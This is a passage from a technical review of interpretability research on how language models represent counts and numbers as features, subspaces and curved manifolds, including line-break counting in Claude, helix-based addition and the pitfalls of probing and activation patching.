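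f(t) = (1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t)/5

This falls from 1 at t = 0 to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the far side of the loop. The rebound is the ringing that the team saw in their probes. It appears because the faster waves that would have cancelled it were cut off.

The second wave also makes comparisons sharper. With 150 counts around the loop, a boundary head's score ten characters from its peak is 0.91 of the maximum on a flat circle, but 0.83 on this curve.

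From layer 0 to layer 3, the probes' peaks become narrower and the ringing becomes stronger, as this account predicts if the model is packing in more resolution. But the need for resolution doesn't fully explain the shape. Although the team's simulation of points on a sphere also produces ripples, boundary heads need a linear map that slides the curve along itself, and a curve with arbitrary ripples has no such map. A curve made of sine and cosine pairs has one, because rotating each pair by the right angle moves every point along by the same amount. Claude's curve is close to this kind, with sine and cosine components explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. The ripples may therefore be regular because the model needs to compare counts.

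Text statistics are a less obvious explanation here than for months, because a character count is not a word that appears near other words.

### Changing the count

To test whether Claude uses the six-dimensional subspace, Gurnee and colleagues ablated it in one early layer, with ablation of a random subspace of the same size as the baseline. Claude's loss rose substantially when the next token was a newline and very little otherwise. They caution that such an ablation could also damage other features in superposition with the count, but they think this is less likely here because the count is active on almost every token.

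Their second intervention changed the count to a chosen value. In the aluminum example, where the true count is 42, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count c:

h̃ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They edited the character count in three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens, and set the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called" to keep the two consistent. Changing only the part of the activations inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

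These experiments are strong evidence that Claude reads the count from this subspace. They aren't evidence for the curve over the features, because the substituted averages lie on the curve and are also well approximated by combinations of the ten features.

The team also tested their account of the attention heads by looking for text that would make the heads attend to the wrong place. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, the characters @@ mark a place where counting should restart. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to @@ instead. When the team inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, these heads also attended to it, and Claude no longer reliably predicted the line break.

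Any stray characters might have had this effect, so the team tried 180 two-character sequences. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly related to code or used as delimiters, such as >>, }} and ||. Sequences that drew more attention away from the usual targets also tended to do more damage. The trick even worked when the team asked Claude directly which of two lines was longer. This test is more impressive than the ablation because the team used their explanation to find an unexpected error. But it only supports their account of where the heads attend, since the result would have been the same whatever the shape of the curve.

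### Starting without features

Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, partly to find out whether features were worth the trouble. They made little progress, for three reasons:

- They didn't know what to look for. They had not separated the line width from the character count, and their probes targeted mixtures of the two.
- They didn't know where to look. They had not expected the model to store the line width only at newlines.
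- They didn't know what form it would take, and began with one-dimensional regression probes.

Features helped with each of these. In an attribution graph, the team saw connections from features at the previous newline to features that predict a line break. In one of the heads responsible, the strongest pair of features was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" and "the current character count is 35–50". This pair contains both variables and shows where the model compares them. Because several counting features were often active at once with different strengths, the team began to suspect that the model represents the count along a curve.

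Before running systematic tests, however, the team saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could not tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. Their roles became clear only when the team used synthetic data with known counts. The team could use the features to choose which variables to test, but needed labels to confirm them.

This is the best available case for using features for orientation, but it is one team's experience on one problem. The team might also have found the variables with a second round of probing, and its members work at a company that has invested heavily in sparse dictionaries.

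### The complexity tax

The team calls the relation between the two main views feature–manifold duality. The ten features and the position on the curve each describe the count completely, up to reconstruction error. The duality extends to computation, so a boundary head can be described either as a table of interactions between count features and width features or as a twist of one curve relative to another.

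The feature description is much longer than the curve description. If ten features encode the count and another ten encode the width, a full table for one boundary head has 100 entries, and the tables for three heads have 300. On the curve, the main fact about each head is a single number, its offset. The feature description is accurate but needlessly complicated, and Gurnee and colleagues call its extra length a "complexity tax".

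An analyst using the feature view can also overlook part of the representation. A label like "35 to 55 characters" correctly describes one feature but gives no information about the other nine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about dictionaries in general, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the features that tile a manifold have geometric meaning only as a whole group. The feature and manifold views are therefore equivalent only once the analyst has grouped the right features.

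Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned counting features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the division of the curve into features is not arbitrary. If larger dictionaries had divided the curve ever more finely, the number of features would have depended on the dictionary and not on the model. Some splitting did occur, with three features covering roughly the same counts, from 20 to 45. One was active at all line widths, one was more active on wide lines, and one was more active on tokens near the end of the line.

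Finding the curve also takes resources, mainly researchers' time. The team had to identify the variable, build data with known values and work out the geometry by hand. They call the result an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and want automatic methods for finding such structures.

### How far one task can support the position

Line breaking is an unusually favorable case for all four descriptions because the variable is a number, a short program can label every token with it, and Claude does the task well. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the representations are so clean because Claude is good at the task. *Count Me If You Can*, by Bai and Mehrotra, examines counting in two models with about 30 billion parameters that fail as the numbers grow. Linear probes could still recover large counts when the models answered incorrectly, but the average activations for neighboring large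 counts were three to six times closer together than those for small ones, so a researcher who studied only the large counts would have found a much less orderly curve.

The numerical steps are also the only ones that the study describes in more than one view. For the semantic steps, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word, the team used only features. They also did not determine how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token and uncertainty about its own count. The study therefore shows that the views are complementary for a few scalar variables, but not that every group of features has a simpler geometric description.

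Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the measurements on it. In 2026, several groups looked for the same structure in open models instead.

### The curve in open models

Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech ran the broadest comparison in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where the line ended. They then fitted linear probes for the character count at each layer and ran PCA on the average activations at the layer with the best probe.

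| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | Variance in the count explained | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 87% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 85% | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 72% | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 6 (smallest size) | 36% | 78.8% |

The better models had smooth, ordered curves, and the open dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B contained features that peaked at different counts, as in Claude. Size alone doesn't explain which models can do the task. GPT-2-XL predicted 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m, probably because their training data differed. Automatically generated labels often didn't describe what the counting features did, so an analyst who relied on them could have overlooked the whole family.

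Unlike in Claude, the best layer was never one of the first two in any of the seven models that Sinii and Balagansky probed. Three components also usually captured what took six in Claude. The packing account may explain the smaller number of components, since a model that tracks the count less precisely needs fewer ripples. For counts spread evenly from 0 to 149, a probe that explains 87% of the variance has a typical error of about 16 characters, compared with about 5 for Claude's probes. The teams used different data and layers, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

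Sinii and Balagansky made no interventions, but *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports some in Llama-3.1-8B. At a line width of 150, the model broke lines 7.6 characters too early. Ablating the three main components of the average activations at layer 5 raised this error to 22.5 characters, while ablating three random dimensions had no effect. The subspace result therefore holds in an open model.

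The evidence for the helix itself is weaker, because its period probably reflects the range of counts that the two teams chose rather than a unit that the model counts in. Both teams found that Llama's curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, but both had fitted it to lines of up to 150 characters. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300, there was no second turn.

Todd and colleagues also located a helix with three probes, one for the count and two for its sine and cosine. Ablating the probes' directions had little effect at widths up to 150, so the model hardly depended on those directions there, even though the helix was readable. They then trained the model to make this helix more regular, without training it on its answers, and its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error to just 12.9, so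 most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere. Training the model so that a single linear probe read the correct count worked almost as well, with an error of 7.9, so a clearer count evidently helps but the exact curve adds little.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on passages of *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths of 30 to 80 characters. The averages formed a smooth spiral only at layers 18 to 22, but the count subspace had its strongest causal effects in layers 0 to 5, where the averages looked more like a compressed line. An analyst who chose a layer by how clean the curve looked would therefore have intervened in the wrong part of the model. Seven of the eight clearest counting features at layer 20 also closely followed the activity of a single MLP neuron, so an analyst could find much of the tiling in Gemma without a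 dictionary.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes the closest match to Claude's boundary heads, though in a different task. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is asked to write sentences with a set number of words, the outputs of three heads in layer 18 peak at different distances from the end of the sentence. The same heads help the model end strings of random characters at the same length as earlier strings in the prompt. In this second task, the heads' keys encode the target length on one curve and their queries encode the current position on another. In two of the three heads, each length on the first curve lines up closely with the matching position on the second, and the similarities show ringing.

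Two of the three authors had worked on the Claude study, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The evidence for the curves consists of similarities and PCA plots, but the team used patching to confirm where the model stores the target length. They replaced the activations at the ends of two earlier strings with activations from shorter strings, and the model then predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length. When they searched ordinary text for strong outputs from the heads, they found them near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets and cells in text tables.

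## When a probe or a patch shows that a model uses a structure

A model can contain a structure that it hardly uses, as with the helix in Llama. Showing that a model uses a feature, a subspace or a curve therefore takes more evidence than showing that the model contains it.

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a link between certain activations and refusal. The next covers the effects of interventions, such as more refusals after an edit. The top rung covers single cases, such as which edit would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it actually answered. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. A successful patch shows that an edit changes refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit would work against new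 ways of tricking the model.

Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, when Engels and colleagues varied the angle in Mistral, the descriptions of a weekday circle and of seven single-day detectors both predicted the result.

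### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe has parameters of its own, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this by giving each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels, the 97% is weak evidence that the model encodes parts of speech.

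The weekday plane shows why simple probes tend to be more selective. There are 128 ways to sort seven days into two groups. A straight line through the plane can produce only 44 of these groupings, including the one that separates the weekend from the working days. A flexible nonlinear probe can learn all 128, so its success in identifying the weekend would be almost no evidence of how the model arranges the days.

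Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property being probed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) therefore tested what happens when a model loses the property. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much its word predictions changed. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large deletion does some damage. As another, they gave the true labels back to the damaged model to see whether its predictions recovered. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model depended on it. The part-of-speech experiment by Belrose and colleagues had the same design but removed the property more precisely.

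A probe may also find the wrong direction for a property that the model does use. Joshi and colleagues cite linear probes that were accurate but whose directions did not reliably steer the model. The next section describes a number probe that misses the direction that has the causal effect.

### A good linear fit to a curve

A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in Claude's character count, although Claude represents the count along a curve. To see how, suppose a model represents each angle θ between −90 and 90 degrees as the point (cos θ, sin θ), with the values spread evenly along this half circle. The best linear probe for θ uses only the second coordinate, sin θ, and explains 98.6% of the variance in θ.

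The half circle is far from straight. Its ends are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the arc, and the midpoint of that line is the center of the circle, one radius away from every activation. The probe doesn't detect this curvature because it can give zero weight to directions that don't improve its predictions.

Predicting the activation from the number, rather than the number from the activation, reveals the bend. The best straight line explains only 83% of the variance in the activations. θ exactly determines the remaining 17%, so it isn't noise. In a real model the activations also vary for unrelated reasons, so an analyst would first average over texts or project onto a subspace for the variable, and then check whether the line's errors still depend on the variable.

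### The patching illusion

Interventions can mislead too. A patch along a direction v changes the output only if the two inputs differ along v and moving along v can affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that v can combine two unrelated directions, each with only one of these properties.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x from its input to its output. The hidden activation is h = (x, 0, x), and the output is

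y = 2h₂ + h₃

The number reaches the output through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is *disconnected*. h₂ is *dormant* because it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
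| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the inner products of v with the base and the source are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The patch adds their difference times v, which is (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the source's number, although h₃ still holds the base's value. For any base x and source x′, the patch sets h₂ to (x′ − x)/2, so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch gets the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changes the output through h₂, though patching either direction alone doesn't change the output.

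The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP has many disconnected dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden neurons to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected. To test for the illusion, Makelov and colleagues delete the disconnected part of v and patch along what is left. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion.

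### Names and facts in GPT-2

They looked for the illusion in a task where GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to". Researchers had already found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups but contributes almost nothing to the task.

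Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for the signal inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, on average. A value above 100% means the model tended to prefer the wrong name after the patch.

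| Location | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later layer, so for the residual stream direction, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the main name-copying heads do not read. This direction passed the test, but the MLP direction failed it, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

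In the larger GPT2-XL, they found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These directions also stopped working when their disconnected part was removed. In layers 20 to 35, the edits made by a well-known fact-editing method are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction of this kind. This may explain why the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the facts. A successful edit therefore doesn't necessarily show where the model stores a fact.

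### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* applies the test to (0, 0, 1), the direction in the toy network that everyone considers genuine. The output ignores any multiple of (0, −1, 2), because 2·(−1) + 2 = 0. Removing the component of (0, 0, 1) along (0, −1, 2) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the genuine direction fails the test.

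The 20% figure holds only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because deleting its disconnected part leaves a multiple of the same vector. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, whose output is a single number. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

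Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part, because the inputs determine which directions the activations vary along, and that variation need not avoid directions that the next matrix ignores. They conclude that having a disconnected part is not enough to make a direction illusory.

They count the MLP patch as a failure to find anything because it changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time. They also object that a preference can fall by half without any real change in behavior, for example if a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true, but GPT-2 initially favored the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, leaves about 6 to 1. Their objection to the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training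 may have produced a direction that only returns the source's answer.

Both teams found the name signal in the residual stream and very little of it in the MLP. They disagree about what the MLP direction means. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel, but consider this unlikely, partly because they found the same pattern with random weights. They also acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the illusory direction look genuine, so their conclusion depends on treating components such as MLPs as meaningful units.

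Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, accept that a direction can have a disconnected part without being illusory. They propose a better criterion, which is whether what the patch reads and what it changes are related in the model's normal computation. In English, the gender of a subject doesn't affect whether its verb is singular or plural, but in Pythia-1B they found a subspace in which patching from a sentence about a woman to one about a man shifted the prediction from "is" toward "are". The patch had linked a direction that separates the genders to one that changes the verb. A model can use both directions for other purposes, so neither has to be disconnected or dormant.

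They also mapped how the output changes across the subspace. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects can also be the one that changes the verb. In the gender case, the two directions were perpendicular. This is a warning sign that the directions may be unrelated, though unrelated directions need not be exactly perpendicular.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

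DAS normally uses only rotations, so it can find only flat subspaces. An analyst who suspects a curve might prefer a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
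- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, so that each swap of coordinates produces an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. This works regardless of how the network originally reached its answers.

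The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used the task from the first test of DAS, which involves two pairs of objects. The match to the natural algorithm became much worse in the network's third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps, so the score no longer showed where the variables were. Nonlinear maps gave over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights.

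For the task with the two names, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps scored 100% on models of every size before any training. In the largest model, a nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, while the score of linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

Researchers therefore face a dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they assume part of what they want to test, but if they allow any map, a match is uninformative. This also makes the scores of limited use for comparing the three views. A high score with a rotation doesn't show that a flat subspace is a better description than a curve, because the search didn't include curves, and a high score with an unrestricted map doesn't support a curve either.

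The restriction has to come from outside the search. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they don't have a principled way to set that balance. Testing on new kinds of input also helps, since their nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data.

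In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make such generalization the main test. They accept the theorem and compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. They argue that a network may technically implement many algorithms, but the best explanation predicts what the network will do in new situations. For example, a model that really checks whether a price lies between two limits should also do so for prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict when models would get such variations right.

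They also list three requirements for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers could test the last requirement more often. If a subspace represents the weekday, it should represent Wednesday when the model mistakes Tuesday for Wednesday.

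*Parasite Features* shows that limiting the search to linear maps doesn't ensure that the model uses the structure found. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but earlier searches with rotations had failed to find a variable for the carried 1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also allowed an arbitrary linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and found a subspace that controlled the carry. Ablating it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it. Other parts of the model might have compensated. But the researchers could also use the direction that detects a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no real carry would do.

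### Activations that the model never forms

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a patch can create an activation that the model never produces itself. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius r. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose length is about 1.41r, well outside the disc. The paper proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce points outside almost any shape other than a box lined up with the coordinate axes.

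They found the same problem in practice with steering along mean differences, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and DAS. All three moved activations measurably away from those the models normally form. Some experiments with features go much further and multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

Leaving the normal range can be harmless. In the toy network, h₁ always equals h₃ and h₂ is always 0, so the network never forms the activations (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5). Patching the genuine direction gives (1, 0, 5), but its unusual value of h₁ doesn't matter because the output ignores h₁. In contrast, (3, 2, 1) changes the output through h₂, which is normally 0. Grant and colleagues call the first kind of divergence harmless and the second pernicious, and stress that which one applies depends on the claim. If someone only wants to control the output, the patch that gives (3, 2, 1) works.

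One remedy is to penalize unusual activations while training the alignment. Grant and colleagues did this in the experiment where Alpaca compares prices, and brought the patched activations closer to normal ones without reducing accuracy. However, a patched activation can look normal and still mislead because, as *Parasite Features* points out, the model may form it only on other inputs.

### Tests for each view

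Networks with random weights are a useful control for all three views, because if a method finds the same structure in them, that structure is not something the model learned. The same control applies to feature labels. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic labels can score highly even on random structure.

| View | Probe | Intervention | Commonest false positive | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
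| Sparse features | Compare the feature's strength with labels across its whole range | Ablate the feature, or set it to a strength that occurs in ordinary text | A convincing label that describes only the strongest activations | Check weak activations, and label features from a network with random weights in the same way |
| Linear subspaces | Train a linear probe for the variable, and another on random labels | Patch the subspace and check for the specific answer that the source implies | A patch that reads one variable and changes the output through an unrelated direction | Remove the disconnected part, patch the whole component, and test new kinds of input |
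| Curved manifolds | Fit a curve to some values and test it on individual activations for others | Move activations along the curve to values left out of the fit | A smooth curve that comes from averaging or text statistics and that the model doesn't use | Make edits of the same size that leave the curve but stay in its subspace, and compare the effects |

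## Whether models compute with curves or with straight lines

Claude finds the end of a line of text by rotating one curve of counts relative to another, so the curves seem to be part of the calculation in that task. Another model may contain a curve without computing with it. Most curves extend furthest in one direction, and a later layer could read only the position along that direction. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) therefore treats the shape inside a concept's subspace only as a candidate for what the model computes with.

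Numbers are a good test case because researchers have found curved representations of them in several models, and because some calculations require more precision than others. Adding 47 and 38 requires their exact values, while approximate values are usually enough to tell which is larger.

### Adding numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models solve 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these problems. After GPT-J's first layer, the activations for different numbers contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a component that rises roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these with a slower cycle of 100 into one formula for the activation of a number a:

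h ≈ C·B(a), where B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

B(a) has nine entries: the number a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted by regression, maps these entries into activation space. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a curve that winds around a line as it advances. With four periods, each number has a position on four circles at once.

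A model can then add numbers by adding angles. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 47 is at 169.2 degrees and 38 is at 136.8. These angles add to 306 degrees, the position of 85. An error of 10 degrees would put the answer off by about 3. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 47 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288. These add to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which gives a last digit of 5. Here an error of 10 degrees is less than a third of a unit. The model can therefore use the circle with period 100 to narrow the answer to numbers around 85 and the circle with period 10 to find the last digit.

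A straight line doesn't protect against error in this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, which for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6. When they added pairs of points on this line, the result was closest to the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100. GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of these sums right.

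*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* tested whether GPT-J uses the helix to compute a + b. It ran the model on a prompt whose first number was not a, replaced that number's activation with the point the helix formula gives for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. The table shows the rise at the best layer for each replacement.

| Replacement | Rise in the right answer's score |
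|---|---|
| The real activation for a | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components of the real activation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial is also a smooth curve, so its low score suggests that GPT-J needs the repeating pattern and not just any curve. Leaving out the line lowers the score only slightly, so addition seems to depend mainly on the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the helix's success can't be explained by nine functions being able to fit anything. But on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the activations also contain numerical structure that the helix doesn't capture.

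Kantamneni and Tegmark describe GPT-J's method as a "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few attention heads, turn this helix into an answer.

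They have good evidence for the second and fourth steps. At the last token, for instance, the helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the real activation better at some layers than 27 principal components did. The third step is the actual addition, and they could not isolate how the MLPs do it. Adding angles requires multiplication, since

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and they suspect that the MLPs approximate identities of this kind.

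GPT-J's mistakes fit the account. About 74% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. Numbers that differ by 10, such as 75 and 85, share the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so misreading the largest circle would be expected to produce this error. Failing to carry a 1 would also cause such errors, but they were no more common on problems that require carrying.

The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, so Llama may add partly in another way. Unlike the other models' MLPs, Llama's have a gate, which multiplies two values computed from the same activation.

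### Adding months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and later converting 14 to February. Models represent months, like weekdays, on a circle, so a model could instead start at August (240 degrees) and rotate 180 degrees to reach February (60 degrees).

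They used distributed alignment search at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching an eight-dimensional subspace changed the starting month with 93% interchange accuracy, and patching another changed the number of months to add with 98%. Just after this MLP, the accuracy for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and a subspace for the answer had appeared. This layer showed the same pattern for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and, to some extent, plain addition.

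They then patched between tasks. Copying the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, and such patches gave the predicted month about as often as Llama answers correctly without edits. In the other direction, copying it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. These patches gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. They also distinguished questions whose answers are the same month, such as those with sums of 3 and 15. A position on the month circle could not distinguish these, because both sums fall on the same point.

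Llama's mistakes are also evidence against rotation. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but its accuracy was 55% when the sum was larger and the answer wrapped around past December. Rotation would work equally well in both cases, because passing December is like any other step around a circle. For many of the questions that Llama got wrong, patching its activations into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum, so Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

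The addition itself uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to find these circles, then used them to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. On average, the answers moved to the intended values, but the edits had to be ten times as large as the original signal and failed on some prompts. Better evidence comes from the neurons in layer 18, where 28 of the 14,336 write strongly to the subspace for the sum and fall into groups that each handle one period.

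| Task | Unedited accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only these neurons in the layer 18 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

(The rows for months, weekdays and hours cover questions that add at most one full cycle.)

These neurons may also perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. On the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of them read one number through the gate and the other through the second input, so the MLP multiplies the two readings. The formula for cos(x + y) requires this kind of multiplication. On plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both inputs.

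Adding angles doesn't require a carried digit, which may explain why earlier searches for one in Llama had little success. The findings are also compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed models' answers by moving the starting day around its circle. They made those edits at the starting day's own token, where Feucht and colleagues also found a circle. At the last token, a circle for the answer became reliably readable only in layers 22–25, well after the addition. Llama therefore seems to represent the input and the answer on the weekday circle but calculate with different circles.

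Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February. They also can't explain how it numbers the weekdays, because their patches worked best with Monday counted as 5.

### Comparing numbers along a line

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) make the best case that models compute with straight lines. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers, which it always gets right. They found that the model compares the numbers using one direction for each number, even though its activations for numbers are curved.

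The design relies on the fact that Qwen first computes the position of the larger number and then retrieves the number at that position. Suppose the prompt contains 12 and 61, so the answer is 61. The researchers patch in part of the activation from a prompt with 99 and 61, in which the first number is larger. If the patch succeeds, Qwen answers 12, because it now selects the first position, where the number is still 12. A patch that just copied 99 into the answer would not count.

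Hindupur and colleagues trace the comparison through these stages:

1. At the first number, after layer 13, the position along a direction u rises with the size of the number, roughly as its logarithm.
2. One attention head in layer 14 copies this information to the second number's token, where it lies along a new direction, v₁.
3. The second number already has a direction of its own there, v₂. The two contributions add up to v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ rise with them.
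4. MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 work out from this sum which number is larger.

Because v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, each pair of numbers is a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. The table shows how often each patch succeeded on 400 held-out examples, judged by the first digit of Qwen's answer.

| Patch | Success when the first number differs | Success when the second number differs |
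|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94.0% | – |
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
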